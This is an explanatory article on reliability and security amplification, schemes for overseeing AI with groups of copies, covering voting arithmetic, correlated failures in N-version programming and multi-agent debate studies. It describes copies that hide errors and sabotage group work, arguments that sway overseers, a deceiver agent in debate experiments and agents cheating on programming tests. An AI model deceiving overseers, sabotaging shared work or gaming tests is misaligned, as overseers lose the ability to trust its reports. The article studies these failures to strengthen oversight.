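# Reliability amplification and security amplification: correcting random and input-specific failures in oversight built from many copies

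## Building an overseer from many fallible copies

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two proposed fixes for a method of supervising advanced AI in which the overseer is a group of copies. An overseer is the person, model or group whose judgment trains or checks an AI system. Each copy is a fresh run of the same person or, since nobody can copy people, of a model that has learned to imitate a person. The copies divide a hard question among themselves and assemble an answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named both fixes in October 2016. He worried that such a group could be more capable than any of its members and also easier to break.

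Suppose ten copies of a careful person split a task into ten parts, so interdependent that one bad part ruins the result. Each copy fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten copies succeed with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, about 90.4%, so the group fails on nearly 10% of its tasks. The group can do more than one person can, but it fails roughly ten times as often. If ten such groups split a still larger task in the same way, the failure rate rises to 63%. Using more reliable people only delays the problem. If each copy fails once in a million tries, a group needs a million members to reach a 63% failure rate, but six rounds of splitting every part in ten produce that many.

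### Why use a group at all

To train a machine-learning system, developers need some way to score its work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the score can come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go. A person can label a picture or judge whether a car drove well. Neither method works for tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such work, or take in enough of it to judge whether somebody else has done it properly. Waiting for the outcome, such as several years of growth figures for economic policy, gives a signal that is far too slow to learn from. Developers tend to pick a short-term proxy instead, and a strong learner will exploit the gap between the proxy and the real goal. For example, a system trained hard to raise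 users' reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users.

A group of copies is meant to supply the missing judgment. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the example of network defense. Someone who could never defend a whole network can still break "defend a collection of servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The same person can do the smallest pieces of the job, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes people have both abilities. If they do, their judgments on small pieces can be combined into a judgment on the whole that nobody could have made directly.

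Capability amplification is the general name for turning many weak copies into a slower, more capable group. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives the example of a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with access to the system asks it three easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The system answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system had every fact it needed but could not combine them by itself. Each of the three easier questions is a subquery, a smaller question that one member of the group asks another to help answer a larger one. In fuller versions of the scheme, a copy that receives a subquery may start copies of its own and split the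 question again.

The group does not need to be efficient. In Christiano's example, it has a day per task and a single run of the weak system takes a second, which allows 86,400 runs even if they happen one after another. That is too slow for a working product, so in a second step, called distillation, developers train a fast model to imitate the slow group or to produce work that the group approves of. Copies of the fast model then form a new group, which can tackle somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano calls the whole procedure iterated amplification.

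Christiano and colleagues describe one way to run the cycle. A person receives a question, poses a fixed number of subqueries to the current model, one at a time, and then writes a final answer. A second model trains on records of these sessions to imitate the person, which saves the person most of the work. The second model then answers many more questions with the current model's help, and the current model trains on the results. At first the current model answers at random, so the person is in effect working alone. The model first learns the answers the person can give unaided. The person can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. Its abilities stay slightly behind those of the combined system it is trained to imitate.

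They tested this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. These results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but they leave open whether people can divide up real tasks, as the paper acknowledges, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place. The experiments also did not test the failures that reliability and security amplification are supposed to correct, because such an algorithm doesn't make random mistakes and can't be swayed by an argument.

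Distillation alone does not lower the failure rate. A model that faithfully imitates a group that fails 10% of the time will also fail 10% of the time, and the next group consists of ten copies of that model. This is how the failure rate in the example above reaches 63% after two cycles.

The cycle approximates an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine. Each copy of the person can therefore consult further copies, without end.

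Nobody could run HCH, but it indicates how far the method could go. Christiano argues in *Capability amplification* that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges on something very similar to HCH, so the cycle cannot go beyond that limit. He was unsure how much this rules out. His test case is writing a good textbook on general relativity using copies who have never learned calculus and who each last a single day. No copy has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across a large number of copies, who must somehow still write correct sentences about it. He concedes that this sounds hard.

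Others doubted the programme as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a critique, published by MIRI, in which he could find no "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the scheme worked. He thought Christiano's reply to one difficulty tended to make another worse. A more recent sceptic, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), expects systems built by iterated amplification to be too weak to matter much to the dangers of superintelligence, but keeps a related idea of Christiano's, an agent that takes only actions its supervisor would approve of.

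These are serious objections to iterated amplification as a route to powerful and safe AI. But they don't change the arithmetic of the ten copies, which applies whenever several runs of one model share a job and one bad part can spoil the whole.

### What counts as a failure

Christiano counts a copy as failing when it stops being corrigible, not whenever it makes a mistake. A corrigible agent is honest and cooperative towards the person it serves, and willing to accept correction. *Corrigibility* (2017) lists things he would like an AI to help him do, including finding out whether he built the right AI and fixing it if he did not, staying informed about its behaviour, and remaining in effective control of his resources. He credits the concept to Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles. Much earlier discussion dealt with narrow cases, such as whether a machine will let people switch it off,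 and he deliberately broadens the term to cover the whole attitude. In a group of copies, corrigibility means that each one makes an honest effort at its part and helps the others notice and correct mistakes.

Christiano most fears a copy that stops cooperating, because ordinary mistakes leave the means of correction in place. Suppose that one copy in the network example reads a log file and misses a suspicious line. The mistake may be serious, but the copy will explain how it reached its verdict if another copy asks, and will change the verdict when somebody points to the line. Now suppose that the copy sees the line, understands it and reports that all is well. The rest of the group is then working from a false report, and the copy that could best explain the error is hiding it.

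Christiano goes further and claims that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent that slightly misunderstands what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would prefer it to understand better, so it will help to correct the misunderstanding and try to build successors that understand better. He compares such systems to walkers along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back towards the middle after a small stumble. A system in which every error persists is more like a walker on a balance beam. If he is right, a group whose aims drift a little with each round of amplification may still notice and manage the drift.

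The claim affects which errors count as failures. Small misunderstandings probably occur in almost every run of every copy, and if each of them counted, "fails 1% of the time" would mean very little. In Christiano's view, the small ones get corrected along the way, so only runs in which a copy stops being corrigible altogether need to be counted. Each run then either fails or does not, and one can try to lower the probability of failure. In autumn 2016 he had framed the aim as keeping agents "benign", meaning that they optimise in accordance with people's preferences. By June 2017 he thought he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along, because its definition only has to be roughly right.

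It is unclear how far to trust this account, which Christiano himself describes as "not at all formal". *Corrigibility* reports Yudkowsky's objection that an AI might look corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano disagrees because he thinks corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than sit inside it as a rule to re-examine. But he grants that if a system has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning can fail like any other learning. For the ten copies, this means that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection against its own lapses, and something else has to catch them.

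### A bad day and a bad argument

A copy can stop cooperating for two different reasons, and Christiano illustrates each by imagining copies of himself. In the first example, he supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an "irresistible urge to watch the world burn". The day's question didn't cause the urge, and a second copy given the same question would almost certainly behave well. This is random failure, which happens at about the same small rate whatever the input and independently from one copy to the next. In a large group of such copies, it is very unlikely that more than a few will fail at the same time.

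The other example is a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies see the argument, all ten will become saboteurs, because they all share the weakness it exploits. This is an input-specific failure, which happens with high probability on certain inputs and so affects the copies together. Christiano calls such an input an attack, though nobody need have designed it. When developers optimize a system hard for a person's approval, the search may find inputs to which that person responds unreasonably. Distillation also passes the weakness on, because an input that makes people behave badly will probably do the same to a model that imitates them well.

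Christiano proposed a separate fix for each problem. Reliability amplification, which he described on 20 October 2016, combines copies so that the group fails at random less often than one copy does. He envisioned three copies discussing and then voting. Security amplification, which he described on 26 October, combines copies so that an attack on the group is harder to find than an attack on one copy. For this he proposed meta-execution, in which each copy sees only a small piece of the input, though he accepted in a later note that meta-execution is not enough on its own.

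He returned to security amplification in a later post, which is where the urge and the clever argument come from. There he considered whether enough copies, each able to handle only simple questions, could together answer arbitrarily hard ones. He calls this question universality, and the 2016 post had mostly left it aside. If the copies could not do this, breaking questions into pieces small enough to be safe would make the group safe but not very useful.

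He thought security amplification would probably come from the same mechanism that makes the group more capable, while reliability amplification would probably need a different one. He wrote that if reliability amplification works badly, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

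## Telling random failure from input-specific failure

An overseer's average score does not show whether its failures are random or input-specific. Suppose developers test two overseers, A and B, on 10,000 questions with known answers, and each gets 100 wrong. Copies of A fail 1% of the time on every question, while copies of B always fail on the same 1% of questions and never on the rest. Voting among copies will correct almost all of A's errors but none of B's.

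A and B differ in their per-input failure rate p(x), the probability that a copy fails when given input x. For A, p(x) is 0.01 on every input, while for B it is 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.01 over all inputs.

Now three copies answer each question, and we take the majority answer. We assume that on any given question the copies fail independently, each with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. For A this is 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%, so the majority makes about 3 mistakes in 10,000 questions, compared with 100 for a single copy. For B, p is either 0 or 1 on each question, and the formula leaves both values unchanged, so the majority still makes 100 mistakes.

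B does worse if an adversary chooses the question, because the adversary can pick one that B always gets wrong, and B will then fail however many copies vote. Choosing the question doesn't help the adversary against A, because A is equally likely to fail on every question.

### Counting joint failures

To tell A from B, give each question to two fresh copies and count how often both fail. On input x that happens with probability p(x)², so the expected rate over the whole test is the average of p(x)². Writing E for the average over inputs and Var for the variance, which measures how much p(x) differs from one input to another, the definition of variance gives

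E[p(x)²] = (E[p(x)])² + Var[p(x)].

If every input were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the two copies would fail together at the square of the average failure rate. Any excess over the square means some inputs are harder than others. A should produce 1 joint failure in 10,000 questions, and B should produce 100.

A version that takes less compute is to run a second copy only on the questions the first copy got wrong. The second copy nearly always succeeds with A but repeats every failure with B.

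Both versions need an answer key, and agreement between copies is a poor substitute for one. On yes-or-no questions, two copies of A disagree about 2% of the time and two copies of B never disagree, so anyone who judged reliability by agreement would prefer B.

The result also depends on what varies between the copies. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, p(x) can only be 0 or 1, and every failure is input-specific. If developers train several models from different random starting points and draw copies from all of them, some copies might fail on a question that others answer correctly. Two copies can also fail together because they shared a search tool that was temporarily broken, so it helps to ask the question again later before concluding that the failure is input-specific.

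### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. Engineers had long made hardware more reliable by duplicating parts, and they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

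Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that that hope is met only under a strict condition. They considered, for each input, the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. This is p(x), with programmers in place of copies. They proved that programs drawn at random from the population fail independently if and only if this proportion is the same for every input, leaving aside inputs that have zero probability of occurring.

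They illustrate the theorem with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and one condition is chosen at random for both coins. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The coins don't influence each other, but their results are correlated because they face the same conditions. Programmers who have never met can fail together for the same reason. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that failures are independent.

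The effect can be large even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. Voting among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have allowed a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions because almost nobody had data on real ones.

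Data came a year later, in 1986, when Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* on 27 programs that students had written from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

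The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have been expected to fail on about 127 inputs. More than one failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed together on two of them. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

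The published counts are detailed enough to apply the joint-failure test directly. Two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 expected if failures were independent. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. Voting among three random programs would have reduced this to about 37, counting any input on which at least two of them fail as a failure. That is a nineteenfold improvement, but if failures were independent it would have been more than six hundredfold. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time.

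The students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which may help explain why their programs failed together. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one program treated three points as lying on a straight line only when the angle between them was zero, and omitted the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

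A shared misconception did not always produce shared failures, though. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight times did it cause more than one program to fail on the same input. Looking for similar mistakes in the code would have overestimated how often the programs failed together here, which is a good reason to count failures on the same input instead.

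Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from their result, since they had tested one application, with student programmers, and the longest program was 1,004 lines. They also raised the possibility that ordinary testing catches faults unique to one program and misses the shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs being debugged, and finds that debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Similarly, training an overseer to avoid easily noticed failures would improve its average score, but the remaining failures could increasingly be ones that all its copies share. Copies of one model also have more in common than students at two universities, so their errors probably overlap at least as much, though only measurements on language models can show how much.

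### Where voting stops helping

Most real overseers will fall between A and B. Take an overseer C whose copies fail 60% of the time on 1% of questions and about 0.4% of the time on the rest, which again averages 1%. On one of the hard questions, a majority of three fails with probability 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³, or about 65%, so voting makes failure more likely than the 60% for a single copy. With eleven voters the probability is 75%, and it approaches 100% as more are added.

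Over all questions, a vote among three copies of C lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.65%, because it removes nearly all the failures on ordinary questions. Adding more voters raises the rate again, to 0.68% with five, 0.75% with eleven and eventually back to 1%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions did best and adding more made the system worse.

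A fourth overseer, D, fails 40% of the time on 2.5% of questions and never on the others. Its average is 1% as well.

| Overseer | How its copies fail | One copy | Two copies, both fail | Majority of three | Very large majority | Majority of three, worst question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% of the time on every question | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | near 0 | 0.03% |
| B | always on 1% of questions | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
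| C | 60% of the time on 1% of questions, 0.4% on the rest | 1% | 0.36% | 0.65% | 1% | 65% |
| D | 40% of the time on 2.5% of questions | 1% | 0.40% | 0.88% | near 0 | 35% |

With enough voters, the majority gets a question wrong if a copy fails on it more than half the time, and right if a copy fails less often than that. The error rate after voting is therefore the share of questions on which a copy usually fails, which is 1% for C and zero for D.

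D also shows a weakness in the joint-failure test. It produces more joint failures than C, yet a large enough vote corrects them, while no vote of any size gets C's failure rate below 0.65%. Running two copies per question is enough to detect that some questions are harder than others, but not to show whether the failure rate on the hard ones is above or below one half. Developers can find out whether voting will work by running many more copies on the questions that both copies failed.

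Aksu (2026) proves a general version of the limit in *Odds Law*. In his model, the voters are independent given everything they have in common, which might include their training and a misleading document as well as the question. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is right less than half the time. (The theorem sets aside situations where that chance is exactly one half.) If shared causes never make the voters right less than half the time, correlation only means that more voters are needed for a reliable majority. If shared causes sometimes do, adding more copies will not correct the majority in those situations.

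Aksu also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated committee is equivalent to. If n voters have correlation γ between their errors, the effective committee size is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), which never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The joint-failure test gives the estimate γ ≈ (q − p²)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the average failure rate and q is the joint failure rate. The result is 0 for A, so every voter counts in full, and 1 for B, so a committee of any size is equivalent to a single copy.

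The formula for effective size matches only how much the share of votes varies from one question to the next, so it does not predict how often the majority will be wrong. By this measure, C is equivalent to at most about 2.8 independent voters and D to at most about 2.5. D therefore looks slightly worse, even though a large vote can correct D but not C.

The threshold of one half also assumes that all the wrong votes go to the same answer, as they must when there are only two possible answers. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) shows that with r possible answers, if all the wrong ones are equally likely and the most common answer wins, voting helps as long as each voter is right more than 1/r of the time. With three possible answers, voting would therefore help C even on its hard questions, where its copies are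 right 40% of the time. But the paper adds that if most errors fall on one wrong answer, the system behaves as though there were only a few possible answers. A persuasive bad argument probably leads every copy to the same wrong conclusion, so one half is the safer threshold when attacks are a concern.

Asking one checker the same question repeatedly has the same limit. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a randomized checker that accepts any given submission either at most a third of the time or at least two thirds of the time. He proves that replacing one run with a majority vote of N independent runs on the same submission does not change which submissions the checker usually accepts. The chance that the majority verdict differs from the checker's usual verdict is at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1% for 83 runs. So if the checker usually accepts a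 bad submission, a majority vote of 83 runs will accept it more than 99% of the time. The theorem does not cover calls to an AI judge whose errors are correlated. Lu points out that a judge's agreement with itself does not show that its original verdict was right.

### Rare inputs and inputs that are hard to find

The share of inputs on which an overseer behaves badly is a sensible measure if inputs arrive at random, as we have assumed so far, but not if something is searching for the bad ones. Christiano therefore measures an overseer's security by how difficult it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. If this is difficult enough, nobody will find such an input in practice.

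The two measures are related, but only in one direction. Common bad inputs are always easy to find. If 1% of inputs are bad, anyone who tries inputs at random will hit one after about 100 attempts. But rare ones can be easy to find too. If one input in a trillion makes an overseer fail, and all of those inputs contain the same odd phrase, a patient person could discover the phrase in an afternoon, even though a random sample of a million inputs would very probably contain none of them.

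The searcher may be the developers' own training process. Suppose it generates 100 bad answers and keeps any that the overseer approves. A wrongly approves each with probability 1%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A fresh copy of A would reject that answer 99% of the time. If B's blind spots cover 1% of bad answers, its chance of approving at least one is also about 63%, but every fresh copy of B will approve the same answer again. A search that keeps whatever scores well will continue to accumulate such answers.

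Christiano wants each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, say by doubling it. Twenty rounds of doubling raise the work about a millionfold, whereas adding a fixed amount equal to the original work each round raises it only 21-fold, which a determined attacker could manage. He also expects the method to need a reasonably secure overseer to start from. If that overseer already fails fairly often on random inputs, the method probably won't work.

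Developers can estimate the share of bad inputs from a random sample, but the difficulty of finding one is harder to measure because it depends on who is searching, what they know about the overseer and how much computing power they have. Christiano accepts that difficulty is not a single number, and asks only that it increase greatly under some reasonable definition. If a long search finds no bad inputs, that is evidence that similar searches would also fail, but weaker evidence that a cleverer search would fail.

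Christiano requires security amplification to prevent only attacks that succeed with substantial probability over a copy's own randomness. If the worst input anyone can find makes a copy fail 10% of the time, a majority vote of three copies reduces the failure rate to 2.8%, and more voters reduce it further. Security amplification therefore has to get the failure rate on findable inputs well below one half, and voting can reduce it from there.

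### Could a failure of motive be independent of the input?

A commenter on Christiano's 2016 post doubted that failures like A's exist at all. Voting helps only if the chance of failure is small on every input, so the commenter reasoned that the post must be about a lapse in the agent's motives that is unrelated to the question. But the commenter expected such a lapse to be triggered by something in the input. If the copies receive only questions too small and simple to trigger a lapse, it is hard to see why they would fail at all. The commenter also asked whether reliability amplification would become unnecessary if developers had perfect methods for training a model to behave well in the worst case.

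Another reader raised a shorter form of the worry, remarking that three identical agents cannot be usefully combined. Christiano agreed and pointed to his definition, which starts from a random draw of agents that is close to a draw of "benign" ones. A benign agent has to behave well on every input. For example, there might be a 99% chance of drawing a copy that is sound on all questions and a 1% chance of drawing one that is hostile on all of them. On any single question, this looks just like A. Overseer B does not qualify even approximately, because every copy of B fails on some questions. The definition makes the assumption explicit but does not establish whether any real overseer satisfies it.

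Some plausible sources of failure do not depend much on the question. The destructive urge in Christiano's example comes from the person's state that day. A language model picks its words partly at random, and an unlucky choice early in a long piece of reasoning could lead to errors in the rest. Separately trained models may also develop different faults. But the commenter is surely right that none of these would cause failures at exactly the same rate on every input. Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant rate unlikely in most applications, and the failure rates of Knight and Leveson's programs were far from constant.

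The purely random failure in the definition is an idealisation, and voting can help without a constant failure rate. The quantity 3p² − 2p³ is smaller than p whenever p lies between zero and one half, so three copies do better than one on every input in that range, even if some inputs are much harder than others. The benefit is smaller when the rate varies, as with the nineteenfold improvement in the trios of student programs.

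Perfect worst-case training would make reliability amplification unnecessary, because p(x) would be zero on every input. But even a guaranteed failure rate of at most one in a million on every input is too high for a group of a million interdependent copies. Voting can reduce this rate because it is far below one half. If three independent copies voted on each of the million parts, the whole group would fail at most about three times in a million.

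## Reducing random failure by deliberation and voting

A majority vote works when the copies' answers can match, as they often will on a yes-or-no question. But if three careful people each write a plan for defending a network, they will produce three different plans, so counting identical ones won't pick a winner. Christiano's scheme for reliability amplification therefore has the copies discuss the problem and then judge one another's proposals.

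### Three copies and an approval vote

A policy is a complete rule for how an agent behaves on every input, and drawing a copy means drawing a policy at random from some distribution. Christiano calls the distribution ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from a distribution of benign policies is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. He also describes a simpler case, a mixture in which the draw yields a good policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. His goal is to turn such a distribution into one that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε, without losing much capability. The procedure may run any number of copies within a time limit such as a day.

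The definition puts no limit on what a failed copy may do, so the scheme has to treat every failure as adversarial and cope with a copy that lies skilfully. This is pessimistic, because a failed copy might write gibberish, which the others would notice at once.

To make a decision, the group draws three copies and lets them talk for a while. Each copy then proposes an action. In the approval vote that follows, each copy marks every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group carries out the proposal with the most marks. If several proposals tie, the group picks one at random.

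If all three copies are good, the action will be good too. If two or more are bad, Christiano counts the decision as lost. As in any majority of three, this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The case that matters most is a single bad copy, which is far more common, with probability 3ε(1 − ε)². Let q be the probability that the group then adopts the bad copy's proposal. The group's failure rate is

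3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3εq + 3ε² when ε is small.

One copy working alone fails with probability ε, so the scheme helps only if q is below about 1/3. (The exact limit is (1 − 2ε)/(3(1 − ε)), which is 33.0% when ε is 1% and 29.6% when ε is 10%.) Choosing one of the three proposals at random would also give a q of 1/3. If copies fail 1% of the time, a q of 1/3 leaves the group's failure rate at about 1%, a q of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.32%, and a q of zero reduces it to 0.03%.

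An approval vote does not automatically beat drawing lots. Suppose that every copy approves its own proposal and that the bad copy approves nothing else. If the good copies also approve only their own, all three proposals tie and q is 1/3. If the good copies approve everything, the bad proposal always wins, with three approvals to two for each good one. The good copies need to approve each other's proposals and reject the bad one. If they always approve each other's, and their verdicts on the bad proposal are independent, q stays below 1/3 as long as each approves the bad proposal less than about 41% of the time. If they approve each other's only half the time, the limit drops to about 26%.

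Christiano expected that any real ability to recognise good proposals would lower the failure rate, and that repeating the procedure could then lower it greatly. His voting rule does not guarantee this. Good copies that approve half of each other's proposals and 40% of bad ones can tell them apart to some degree, yet q is 47% because the bad copy always votes for itself. A different rule avoids the problem by picking one copy at random and letting it choose between the other two copies' proposals. A bad copy can't choose its own proposal, so q is 1/3 if the good copies choose blindly, and lower if they choose better than that. With the same approval rates, and a coin toss whenever a copy approves both proposals or neither, q would be 30%.

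### How persuasive is one bad copy?

The size of q seems to depend heavily on whether the good copies can check a claim for themselves. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. If the two good copies in a trio each resisted that well, and independently, q would be at most about 6%. But the dissenters in those puzzles were mistaken rather than hostile, and a deliberate liar would presumably succeed more often.

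*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) covers a harder case, in which agents must pool evidence that none of them holds in full. Turning one agent into a deceiver raised the number of runs without a majority for the truth from 99 to 309 out of 360. About half of those 309 runs, or roughly 43% of all runs, ended with a majority for a false answer. If q were that high, ten copies that each failed 1% of the time would do better alone than in trios. But the deceiver had the key role in its group, so a bad copy in an ordinary position might do less damage.

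Talking helps the good copies understand why a proposal makes sense, but it also gives the bad copy a chance to persuade them. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents improved only a little on a vote taken beforehand, and more often left all three agreeing on a wrong answer. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) models the chance that a trio loses its correct majority as 3α² − 2α³, where α is the chance that an agent abandons the right answer. According to the paper, real debates don't fit this formula because the agents share a prompt and a question, so they tend to change their minds together, and one plausible wrong argument can lead several of them to the same wrong option. About 41% of the recorded collapses first appeared in the second or third round, so stopping after one round would have avoided some of them, but later rounds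 also corrected mistakes in some debates.

Working in a group can change ε. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents cheated on a programming task when they worked alone, but 33% did so in the first round of working in a team, before they had seen any teammate's work. The experimenters traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Even if q is zero and failures are independent, raising each copy's failure rate from 7% to 33% raises the failure rate of a three-copy vote from 1.4% to about 25%. To predict how well a vote will work, developers therefore need to measure ε under the instructions the group will receive.

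### What ordinary redundancy takes for granted

Computer engineers use the same arithmetic for a simpler case. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) considers three identical circuits and a voting circuit that passes on the majority output. If the circuits fail independently, the trio fails as often as Christiano's scheme would with q set to zero. Here q is zero because each output is a 0 or a 1, so two working circuits always agree and outvote a broken one.

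CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, applies this to language models. In its example, three runs of a model diagnose the same patient, and the group accepts a diagnosis if two of them name the same illness. This is close to ordinary redundancy because two runs can give the same name. Treatment plans would be harder to compare this way, since two good ones might have hardly a sentence in common.

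Christiano illustrates the difficulty with 99 good answers and one bad one. Each copy picks at random among all 100, so it fails 1% of the time. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise one another's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can push the failure rate below 1%. Counting matching answers doesn't help, because three copies will usually give three different answers, and when two match, they are as likely to match on the bad answer as on any particular good one.

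The copies therefore need some ability to judge an answer they did not write. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, rely on this ability alone. One copy generates an answer, several others check it, and if too few approve, the generator starts again. The checkers do not communicate, which is meant to prevent groupthink. The method can work even when there are thousands of acceptable answers and none is common, as long as some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. The failure rate then falls exponentially as spending on checkers rises.

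The checkers don't have to be very accurate. On a mathematics question where a user insisted on a wrong answer, Watts and Sokol's checkers approved 73% of good responses and 21% of bad ones. If Christiano's copies could judge answers that well, and the group released an answer only when at least four of six independent checkers approved it, about one released answer in 4,000 would be bad, instead of one in 100.

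That estimate uses the same approval rate for every bad answer. In practice, some bad answers are more convincing than others, and these make up a growing share of what gets through as the checking becomes stricter. Watts and Sokol found that, when they allowed for this on the mathematics question, each further tenfold cut in failures took about as much work as producing ten extra unchecked answers, compared with about four if all bad answers were equally convincing. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that the most convincing answer is a good one when the number of possible answers is enormous.

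Another option is to compare probabilities instead of finished answers. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates how likely each of the k models was to give that answer. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it returns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models.

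Suppose that two good models choose evenly among the 99 good answers and a malicious third model always gives the bad one. The algorithm does not need any model to judge another's answer. With s set to 2, it never accepts the bad answer, because neither good model would ever give it. It accepts three in four of the good answers it draws. Each attempt therefore produces a good answer half the time, and the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1%.

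The algorithm does not solve Christiano's impossible case either. All his copies have the same 1% chance of giving the bad answer, so they assign the same probabilities to everything, and the algorithm accepts whatever it draws first. The method can help only if models go wrong separately, as independently developed ones might. The safe models must also be reasonably likely to give the same answers, a property Kalai and colleagues call overlap. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9 to the power R. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap between harmless language models may be tiny on long outputs, in which case the algorithm would nearly always return nothing. The algorithm also tends to discard answers that only one model could have found, because a lone "genius" might be the malicious model.

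### Keeping a plan going

Many tasks also require a sequence of decisions, and holding a fresh vote on each one is not enough. Suppose three good copies are defending a network over several weeks, and the best approach is to think hard at the start, form a strategy and then follow it. Each copy forms its own strategy and proposes a different first step. After they vote for one, only the copy that proposed it knows what should come next. If that copy fails in the second week, the other two can't take over, and they may not be able to tell a strange but sensible move from sabotage.

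Christiano responds by assuming that the copies can build a shared plan. For any private strategy one copy could form, the group must be able to develop a joint version that serves the same purpose, so that any good copy can continue it. He would also accept a plan shared by only two of the three copies, provided that the third can judge between them if one later fails.

This is a much stronger requirement than recognising a good proposal, since a copy can approve a strategy without understanding it well enough to complete it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested a far easier task, in which agents exchanged messages to agree on a number and had no preference about which one. Larger groups took longer and agreed less often, and adding a single disruptive agent made the success rate collapse. The experiments used small open models, and the larger of the two did better, so stronger models might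 agree more reliably. Still, the copies in Christiano's scheme would have to agree on something far more complicated, possibly with a bad copy in the discussion.

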